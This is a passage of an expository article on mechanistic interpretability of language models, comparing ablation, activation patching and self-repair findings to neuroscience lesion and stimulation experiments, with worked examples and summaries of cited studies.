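# Ablation, activation patching and fact editing: neuroscience-style experiments on large language models

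## Language models and brains as objects of experiment

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the predictions are good. Nobody picks those numbers by hand, so the engineers who build a model have no design that explains why it gives one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation inside the network. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the field as reverse-engineering the network's internal computations in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

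Much of the experimental work on language models resembles brain research. Researchers record the activity of a part, switch the part off or force it to be active, and observe the effect on behaviour. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), leading figures in the field have called it the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". How well that description fits depends on what the parts are and what an experimenter can do to them.

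### One prompt through a transformer

An experimenter might give the prompt "The nurse said that" to a model from GPT-2, a family that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards. The smallest has 12 layers and 117 million weights, and the largest has 48 layers and about 1.6 billion weights. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names the same kind of network, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. In a decoder-only model, each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

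The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and here it gets four. It looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the small model, and adds a code for the token's place in the sequence. The result is the starting state of that token's residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the stream, and later layers read from it.

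Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. Its attention heads (12 per layer in the small model) move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head working at "that" compares the vector there with the vectors at the earlier positions, gives each position a share of its attention, and adds a mixture of what those positions hold to the stream at "that". Any information about "nurse" that affects the next word has to travel through attention heads. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts each number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the resulting list by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons.

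Since components only ever add, the final state at a position is a plain sum of the initial vector and every update made along the way, if one leaves aside some rescaling steps that keep the vector's size in check:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{0} + \sum_{c}\Delta h_{c}$$

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that components in different layers and positions affect one another only through the residual stream, so an experimenter who controls what enters the stream controls everything a later component can receive.

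At the last position one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities. For this prompt Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, report about 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he". The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits:

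$$\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = e^{\,\text{logit(he)}-\text{logit(she)}}$$

A ratio of 0.14 is therefore a logit difference of about −2. Researchers often prefer the logit difference because it doesn't depend on the other fifty thousand tokens and because, apart from rescaling, it is a sum of separate contributions from each component that adds to the stream.

### Information that is present and idle

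The weights are the entries in all those matrices. Training sets them, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the components produce on a particular prompt, and they change when a word in the prompt changes. Editing a weight affects every later run of the model, whereas overwriting an activation affects only the current run. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares a full readout of weights and activations to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but points out that these numbers alone do not explain how the model works.

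Researchers often analyze recorded activations by training a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the input. If a probe can tell from the residual stream whether a sentence is in the past tense, the stream contains information about tense, but the model may not use it. Later components access the stream only through their weight matrices. If tense shifts the stream's vector along a direction that every later matrix maps to zero, the probe will recover tense perfectly even though erasing it would not change the output.

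Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a 2021 example from Ravichander and colleagues, in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. The same pattern appears in human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only a subset of those signals predicts how people categorise it. Vig and colleagues mention a further weakness of probes. A probe is itself a trained model, so it can be hard to distinguish what the network had computed from what the probe learned to compute.

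### The network as a causal graph

An experimenter therefore has to change something to find out whether a model uses it. Vig and colleagues set up such experiments by treating the network as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. The input comes before every other quantity in the graph, and the output comes last. The network's code specifies this graph, whereas an epidemiologist has to guess at one or infer it from data.

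In this picture, setting an activation by hand means precisely that the program runs as usual up to the chosen component, replaces the value that component has just produced with another, and continues. The arrows into the component no longer matter for that run, but the arrows out of it work as before. The weights and everything upstream stay the same.

The vocabulary for the resulting effects comes from causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In Vig and colleagues' experiments, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head, and the treatment is an edit to the prompt that changes "nurse" to "man".

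Write *x* for the original prompt, *x′* for the edited one, and *z(x)* for the value the chosen component takes on prompt *x*. Let *y* be the ratio p(he)/p(she), so that *y(x′, z(x))* is the ratio when the model runs on the edited prompt with the component held at its old value. Then:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y(x', z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = \frac{y(x', z(x))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

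$$\text{natural indirect effect} = \frac{y(x, z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

With "man" in the prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Dividing this by the original ratio of 0.14 and subtracting 1 gives a total effect of about 92.6. The logit difference between "he" and "she" rises from roughly −2.0 to +2.6. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect over 2,873 similar sentences was about 112. In a copy with random, untrained weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training.

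The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. For example, if an output is the product of two quantities, one of them the mediator, and an edit doubles both from 1 to 2, the output goes from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. Changing either quantity alone takes the output only from 1 to 2, an effect of 1 each. Vig and colleagues were surprised that the sum came close to the total in their gender experiments, given how nonlinear the network is. They also found that the indirect effects were concentrated in a few parts of the network. On a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

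An experimenter can measure these quantities for a single input to a language model by running the same sentence with and without the change and subtracting one result from the other. A drug trial cannot measure them for a single patient, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they get around it by averaging over groups.

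Work on circuits, the small sets of components that researchers hold responsible for particular behaviours, uses "direct effect" in a slightly different sense. Vig and colleagues study how an edit to the input reaches the output, while circuit researchers study the effect of changing one component's activation, with all later components as mediators. The component's direct effect is what it contributes straight to the output through the residual stream while everything later stays frozen. Its total effect is the change in the output once later components have reacted as well. What Vig and colleagues call the indirect effect through a head is therefore, in circuit terms, the total effect of changing that head. A component's direct effect is easy to compute because its contribution is added unchanged to the final sum. Multiplying that contribution by the unembedding matrix and adjusting for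 the rescaling gives its share of the logit difference.

### The comparison, method by method

Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) compares causal interventions on neural networks to burning brain tissue, cooling it and controlling it with light. Most interpretability methods have a similar counterpart in neuroscience.

| Operation | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
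| Recording | Electrodes or imaging sample some of the cells | The program saves every activation, on any number of prompts |
| Permanent lesion | Surgery or injury destroys tissue | The experimenter zeroes weights, in a copy of the model |
| Temporary silencing | Cooling, drugs or light stop cells from firing | Ablation: an uninformative value replaces an activation for one run |
| Stimulation | Small currents or light make cells fire | The experimenter raises an activation or adds a vector to the stream |
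| Transplanting a state | No real counterpart | Activation patching: an activation recorded in one run replaces the one in another |
| Altering synapses | Researchers can erase some memory traces in animals | The experimenter edits chosen weights to chosen values |

Copying a state from one run of a model into another works because both runs use the same weights. The 412th number in the residual stream at layer 6 has the same role in each run, so a value copied from one run is meaningful in the other. Two brains don't match cell for cell, and a single brain doesn't return to the state it was in before the experiment.

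*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, lists the other advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record every neuron without noise or fatigue, and if they forgot to measure something, they can go back to exactly the same neurons and measure it. Neuroscientists have put great effort into the connectome, the map of which cells connect to which, but even a complete map would not show how strong the connections are or which ones excite and which inhibit. Researchers can look all of this up in an artificial network. Laboratories can also study the identical network for years, while an animal dies and its neurons drift or slip away from the probe.

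Even with that much control, researchers struggle to explain language models, partly because of a problem they share with neuroscientists. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, gives two reasons why neuroscientists find it hard to say what a part of a circuit is for. They lack control over their interventions, and they have too few constraints on which functions are candidates. Perfect access to a model solves only the first problem. Olah acknowledges in his note that researchers do not know the space of functions an artificial neuron might perform, so they cannot settle the matter by testing a couple of guesses against each other. Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. If breaking a component makes the behaviour fail, the component matters, but several incompatible explanations of what it does may all predict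 the same failure.

Brains and language models also differ in how they recover from damage. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with a permanent lesion in the same region lose their song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect on singing revealed less about the region's own function than it seemed to. Ablation in a language model resembles only the sudden silencing. The model's weights don't change afterward, so it does not recover over days, though later components may still compensate within the same run. To get something like the recovered bird, an experimenter has to retrain the damaged model, which is a different experiment.

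The parts differ too. An artificial neuron outputs one number per token position and has no spikes, chemistry or upkeep. An attention head can draw on any earlier position in the text, since the model keeps them all available, and this has no obvious counterpart in the brain's anatomy. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, generally favours borrowing from brain research, but it describes transformers as fully observable, discrete and engineered, and brains as partly observable, continuous and subject to biological constraints.

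### How much the comparison is worth

Work on image recognition influenced the approach of much of the field. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if researchers closely studied individual neurons, and even individual weights, and were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features (properties of the input, usually directions in activation space) are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. Their main example was a family of neurons in the vision model InceptionV1. They gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Three used classic methods of visual neuroscience, such as rotating a curve and watching one neuron stop firing as its neighbour starts.

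Studying neurons one at a time was practical in the early visual part of InceptionV1, which by Olah's count has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, against some 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. The method would not carry over easily to language models, since GPT-2 small already has about 37,000 MLP neurons and current models have vastly more. Olah and colleagues also knew that a single neuron could respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

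*A Path Already Walked* notes that researchers have repeatedly changed the unit they treat as basic, from neurons to attention heads to learned features to whole graphs of features. It predicts that another new unit will help less than better statistics on how units relate. Researchers in network neuroscience, which studies brains as graphs, have spent two decades developing such statistics and finding out how they go wrong. They distinguish structural connectivity (which parts are physically linked), functional connectivity (which parts are active together) and effective connectivity (how changing one part affects another). The counterparts in a transformer are weights, correlations between activations, and the results of patching. Fine-tuning might leave nearly all of a model's weights unchanged but still alter how the model routes information, which a comparison of weights alone could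 miss.

The main thing the paper wants to import is the null model. Suppose someone reports that the most connected attention heads in a graph form a "rich club", meaning that they connect heavily to one another. Well-connected nodes have many links to everything, so they will share plenty of links by accident. The finding only means something relative to random graphs with the same number of links per node:

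$$\Phi_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{\Phi(k)}{\Phi_{\text{rand}}(k)}$$

Here Φ(k) measures how densely the nodes with more than *k* links connect among themselves, and Φ_rand(k) is the average of that measure over the random graphs. A ratio of 1 or less refutes the claim. For transformers, the random graphs should also preserve the order of the layers, because information cannot flow backwards through them. The paper proposes that researchers commit to a "graph contract" before they measure anything: which components count as nodes, how effects become links, which prompts they use, which null model they compare with, and what behaviour the graph should predict. It then lists eight claims to test, each with a result that would refute it.

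So far this is a proposal. The paper reports no experiments on transformers, and it warns that the choice of threshold, prompts or null model can each change the answer. It's also debatable how much of this approach comes from neuroscience, since the rich-club measure and several of the others came from physicists and mathematicians who studied networks in general. Brain researchers can add their experience of applying such measures to a system that processes information, and of drawing wrong conclusions from them.

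In a 2022 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah likens interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the binary code and the architecture as the machine that runs it. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, gives a reason to think brains are the better guide. Engineers build computers in layers that hide their workings from one another, which may be why neuroscience methods did so poorly when Jonas and Kording tried them on a microprocessor. Brains and neural networks both change gradually, under pressure from how the whole system performs, and nobody redesigns one part in isolation from the rest. That would explain why single units in both so often track something recognisable in the world. This explanation is a guess, as the author says, but it fits what people have found.

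Sharkey goes furthest and calls the field "spiritually a branch of neuroscience", while granting that this is a subjective way to classify it. But removing a part to see what happens is common across the sciences and outside them. Geneticists knock out genes, and mechanics pull fuses. Someone would have thought of zeroing out an attention head even if computational neuroscience had never existed. Some of the shared ideas, such as representations spread over many units, also date from decades when psychology, neuroscience and AI were much less separate than they are now, so the resemblance may owe as much to shared origins as to borrowing.

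This seems right about ablation itself, but it is a weaker objection to what neuroscientists learned from misreading their ablations, because that knowledge is specific and took a long time to acquire. The finches are one example, and another comes from mice that have to remember a planned movement during a delay of a few seconds. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing one side alone could have suggested that the area hardly mattered, but the two experiments together showed that it has two partly redundant copies, each able to restore the other. Researchers who suspect that a language model has a backup for some component can use the same design.

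In one case, interpretability researchers ran into trouble because they lacked knowledge that neuroscientists already had. In the second half of the 2010s, they made the unwelcome discovery that some neurons in artificial networks have several unrelated meanings, like the one for cats and cars. On Sharkey's account, this brought on the field's first crisis. Neuroscientists had been describing such cells, under the name of mixed selectivity, since perhaps 1998.

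## Ablation: switching a component off

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is hard to label, but an experimenter can still switch it off and measure how much worse the network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). In their networks, how strongly a neuron favoured one class of image was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell without it, and neurons with one clear meaning mattered no more than neurons with several. They also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Switching off neurons reduced accuracy more in these networks than in networks that had learned something general.

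In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* removed attention heads one at a time from the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. The same year, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, by Voita, Talbot and colleagues, removed 38 of the 48 such heads in an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard translation score that runs from 0 to 100. But this model kept training while heads were removed, so the remaining heads could adjust. The experiment is therefore more like permanently lesioning the finches' song region than suddenly silencing it.

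Later work casts doubt on the conclusion that most heads are spare, partly because a head can be useless on most text and important on a little of it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that heads make a sizeable contribution to the output on only a small share of tokens, so they tested each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Averaging over a whole test set would hide most of that contribution. The measured damage also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing activation and on how the rest of the network reacts to the removal.

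### Four replacement values

A component's output can't simply be absent, because later layers will read some number in its place. As before, *z(x)* is the component's activation on prompt *x*. Write *M(x, a)* for the model's prediction on *x* when the experimenter sets that activation to *a*. The untouched model is then *M(x, z(x))*. The four usual kinds of ablation differ only in the choice of *a*:

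$$\text{zero:}\quad a = 0$$

$$\text{mean:}\quad a = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[z(X')\big]$$

$$\text{resample:}\quad a = z(X'),\ \text{with } X' \text{ a random prompt}$$

$$\text{optimal:}\quad a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X,z(X))\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over a chosen set of prompts, and ℒ measures how far the altered prediction is from the original. For language models, ℒ is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Optimal ablation therefore uses the constant that changes the predictions least on average. There is no formula for that constant, so the experimenter starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

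In each case *a* carries no information about the current prompt, but the choice of *a* still matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a component outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. A later step subtracts 10 and multiplies by 4 to give the logit difference between "are" and "is". This difference is normally −4 or +4, so the model assigns a probability of about 98% to the right verb.

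All three kinds of ablation delete the same single fact about the sentence, whether its subject is singular or plural, but their effects on the output differ greatly. With mean ablation, the component always outputs 10, the logit difference is 0, and the model gives both verbs equal probability. With resample ablation, the component outputs 9 or 11 at random, so the model strongly favors the right verb half the time and the wrong verb the other half. With zero ablation, the logit difference is −40 on every prompt, and the model gives "is" a probability of almost 1 whatever the subject. If half the subjects are plural, the average KL divergence is about 0.6 for mean ablation, 1.9 for resample ablation and 20 for zero ablation.

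The later step had only ever received values of 9 and 11, and 0 is far outside that range. (It had never received 10 either, which did no harm because the step is linear, but most of a transformer isn't.) Training adjusts later layers to handle the activations they receive, but it doesn't ensure that they behave sensibly on others. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a network into a combination of internal states that no input would produce.

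Replacing a component's output with its mean rather than with zeros can allow more of a model to be pruned. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) worked backwards through GPT-2 small from its last layer and permanently removed every component whose ablation barely changed the predictions on one task. The task was to supply the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". When they used zeros, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. When they used means, they got a model a third smaller that kept all the MLP layers and just two of the 144 attention heads, and it answered every validation prompt correctly. They attribute the difference to zeros being more likely than means to push later layers outside their normal range.

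### The case for the best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The new value may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may contradict what other components have computed, so that later activations stop making sense. In the verb example, resampling spoofs on half the prompts because it inserts the wrong grammatical number.

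Their argument for the optimal constant uses *g(a)*, the average loss when the component always outputs *a*. The optimal constant is the value of *a* that minimizes *g*. Any other method that ignores the prompt draws its replacement from some distribution, so its loss is an average of values of *g* and can't be lower than the minimum. Since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than these methods do, any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

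In GPT-2 small, this extra damage made up most of the total. Li and Janson tested the model on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which it has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component (an attention head or an MLP layer), the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, so nearly nine-tenths of the apparent harm from zero ablation came from the zeros themselves. Optimal ablation's loss was 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation.

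The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. As a reference, Li and Janson used activations from a copy of the prompt with different names. This preserves nearly everything about the sentence, but someone has to devise carefully matched prompts for each task. Optimal ablation ranked the components much as this reference did, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

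These results make a good case against zero ablation, but optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can miss components that do the same thing on every prompt. If every prompt in the collection calls for a name, and a head signals that a name comes next, a constant can supply that signal and the head will look useless. Zero ablation would remove the signal and show that the model uses it. Mean and optimal ablation measure how much the model needs a component's output to vary from prompt to prompt, while zero ablation, despite its side effects, measures how much the model needs the component to output anything. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compared their pruned models with circuits that researchers had mapped by hand, the pruned models kept only 20% to 57% of the heads in those circuits, depending on the task and settings. One likely reason they give is that a constant could replace some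 of the missing heads.

### Self-repair

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit difference. An experimenter ablates it, and a later head that had been adding nothing now adds 2. The logit difference falls by only 1, and anyone who looks only at the ablation will credit the first head with a third of what it was contributing. In the terms of the previous section, its direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1. Self-repair is the gap between the two changes:

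$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -1 - (-3) = 2$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured both effects of every layer on the score of the model's top answer. They ablated by resampling, which replaced the original activations with activations from 15 other prompts.

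For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. The two measures hardly correlated, except in the last layers.

They found the explanation by measuring every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers changed too. In normal runs, many of them lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the ablation reduced that answer's lead. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. The balance shifted toward the MLP layers with depth,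 and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for nearly all of the recovery.

Researchers had seen backup heads take over in a circuit in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was dropout. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because Chinchilla shows the same effect and DeepMind trained it without dropout. It is puzzling that a network would be robust to damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, and so favors networks that can work without it, but they didn't test this.

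### Rescaling, erasure and noise

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on one kind of prompt, while Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, mostly using a million tokens per experiment, in several families of models. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many of the later layers. They traced part of it to a change in the final LayerNorm's scaling factor, which hardly counts as a response to the missing head.

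The rescaling step before the unembedding, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Heads that support the right answer tend to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing one usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it, and no other component reacts, the logit of the correct token changes by

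$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

As an invented example, suppose the logit was 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. Removing the head would lower the logit to 14.5 if the divisor stayed the same. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit is instead about 14.8, a fall of only 0.2. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, though no other component has taken over its work.

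The replacement value also matters here. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been adding to it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure only as a rough indication.

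The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe, which they call anti-erasure, is a finer-grained version of what the late MLP layers did in the Chinchilla model. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head has written. When the head is ablated, they have less to cancel, which makes up for some of its lost effect. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons in its last MLP layer, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

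The repair is also incomplete and uneven. On average, removing a self-repaired head still makes the model's predictions worse. But the repair for a single head can range from none on one token to overcompensation on another, where the model predicts the correct token more strongly without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism would ever explain all this.

### Backups and counterweights

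Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that there is a single explanation after all. On their account, the components that seem to come to the rescue were already pulling against the ablated one in every normal run, and the ablation merely releases them. The invented example can show why a single ablation doesn't settle the matter. In one version, the later head is a backup that adds nothing until the first head is gone and then adds 2. In the other it is a counterweight, which subtracts 2 whenever the first head adds 3 and adds nothing otherwise. If no other component contributes, the logit differences are:

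| Heads ablated | Later head is a backup | Later head is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| First head | 2 | 0 |
| Later head | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the first head costs 1 in both versions. They come apart only when the experimenter also ablates the later head by itself.

Ahmad and colleagues wanted more than two points of comparison, so they varied the signal by degrees. They asked four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model they found one or two core neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value *z(x)* on a statement and *z(x′)* on its partner, then setting it to *v* gives a dose of

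$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{z(x')-z(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{z(x)+z(x')}{2}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value from the partner. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. A dose of 0 is then the midpoint, 5, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −5. Instead of removing the signal, the experimenter has sent the opposite signal at five times its natural strength. Mean and resample ablation also give each prompt a different dose that the experimenter doesn't choose.

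For doses between −1 and 1, a downstream component's contribution followed a nearly straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 downstream components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, meaning that their support for the verdict grew steadily as the core signal faded. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. If a component had switched on only after a severe loss of signal, its response would have stayed flat and then jumped.

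This is good evidence against an emergency switch, at least for these components. It is weaker evidence that they all oppose the core neuron in normal runs, because a component can have a negative slope whatever its starting point. Both later heads in the table have a slope of −2, for example, but the backup starts from 0 and the counterweight from −2. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and chose their components by whether they promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two experiments differ, though, because swapping a signal for its opposite needn't shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting it often does.

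Other work supports the idea that components oppose each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction instead, as a self-repairing layer would, though they caution that this could be a separate mechanism. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, the model used in much ablation research.

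### Repair in larger models

If repair depends on standing opposition, a model with less opposition should repair less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the task with Mary and John. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into parts that add up exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

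*D* is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and *H* is the harm that reached the output. *R* is the effect of weaker suppression by heads that normally hold down the leading answer, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the effect of rescaling. In the simple example, *D* is 3, *H* is 1, and *R*, *B* and *N* sum to 2.

When an ablation removed a contribution of 0.5, the smallest model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored only about 0.12. Much of the difference came from *R*. In normal runs, the suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so an ablation can release far less suppression in the largest model.

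The largest model still repairs itself, though. When Gupta and colleagues removed a contribution of about 0.85 from it, the harm was 0.58. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these couldn't respond, the harm rose to 0.88. The responses are spread over more heads in the larger models, and some may cancel others, but nobody has tested that yet.

The trend comes from one task and from models released in 2023, although a second family, OPT, shows it too. The other 2026 studies also relied mostly on open models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how much current frontier models repair themselves. If the trend in Pythia continued, ablation would be more trustworthy in frontier models than in the small models on which researchers developed it, but that is a large extrapolation.

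### Necessary, unnecessary and sufficient

Researchers usually run ablations to support a claim that the model needs some component, doesn't need it, or needs nothing else. A large drop in performance is evidence of need only if the replacement value didn't cause the drop. Optimal ablation partly guards against this by using the least harmful constant. If performance still drops a lot, the model must have been using the way the component varies. Self-repair makes important components look less important than they are. Rushing and Nanda think this is often not a serious problem for circuit research, because a few components tend to matter far more than the rest and will stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

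Claims that a component is unnecessary are harder to support. In the table, ablating the backup alone has no effect, but ablating a head with no function would have no effect either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, while the first head is working, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give the same results even if the experimenter also measures the heads' activations and how sensitive the output is to each.

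Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components intact and once without them, and to look for candidates whose effect is larger without them. Li and colleagues used the same logic when they silenced both hemispheres of the mouse brain. In GPT-2 small, this score picked out the known backup heads with an accuracy of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other sets of heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model performs. The score predicted repair much less well in general. In twelve further tests, covering four kinds of head, its correlation with measured repair was in the right direction in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

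Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues, in their 2019 pruning experiments, could remove single heads with so little loss of performance. If so, the experiments showed that a model can perform well without a given head, but that head may still contribute to the output whenever it is present.

To show that a set of components is sufficient, an experimenter keeps the set and ablates everything else. This requires far more replacement values than a single ablation, and the result depends heavily on them. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for the best set of 1,000 connections for the task with Mary and John. The best set they found with optimal constants everywhere else had a loss 88% lower than the best set they found with resampled values. Similarly, the two heads that sufficed for acronyms did so with every MLP layer still in place and a constant replacing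 each missing head.

A set of components can also be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being the set the model normally uses. The backup in the table contributes nothing in a normal run, but it supplies 2 of the original 3 once the first head is removed, so it would nearly pass a test of sufficiency. If several pathways could each produce the behaviour alone, all of them would pass.

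## Lesion studies modelled on cognitive neuroscience

Most of the ablations described so far concern one narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Neuroscientists who study brain damage often ask the broader question of whether two abilities, such as language and arithmetic, depend on separate parts of the brain. Several groups have borrowed two tools from neuroscience, the functional localiser and the double dissociation, to study language models, and they often call their ablations lesions.

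A functional localiser is a short experiment that selects the units to study. The experimenter presents two otherwise similar sets of stimuli, the first of which draws more on the ability of interest, and picks the units that respond more to that set. To find a person's language areas, researchers scan the brain while the person reads sentences and strings of made-up words. Visual areas respond to both because both involve looking at letters, so the comparison excludes them.

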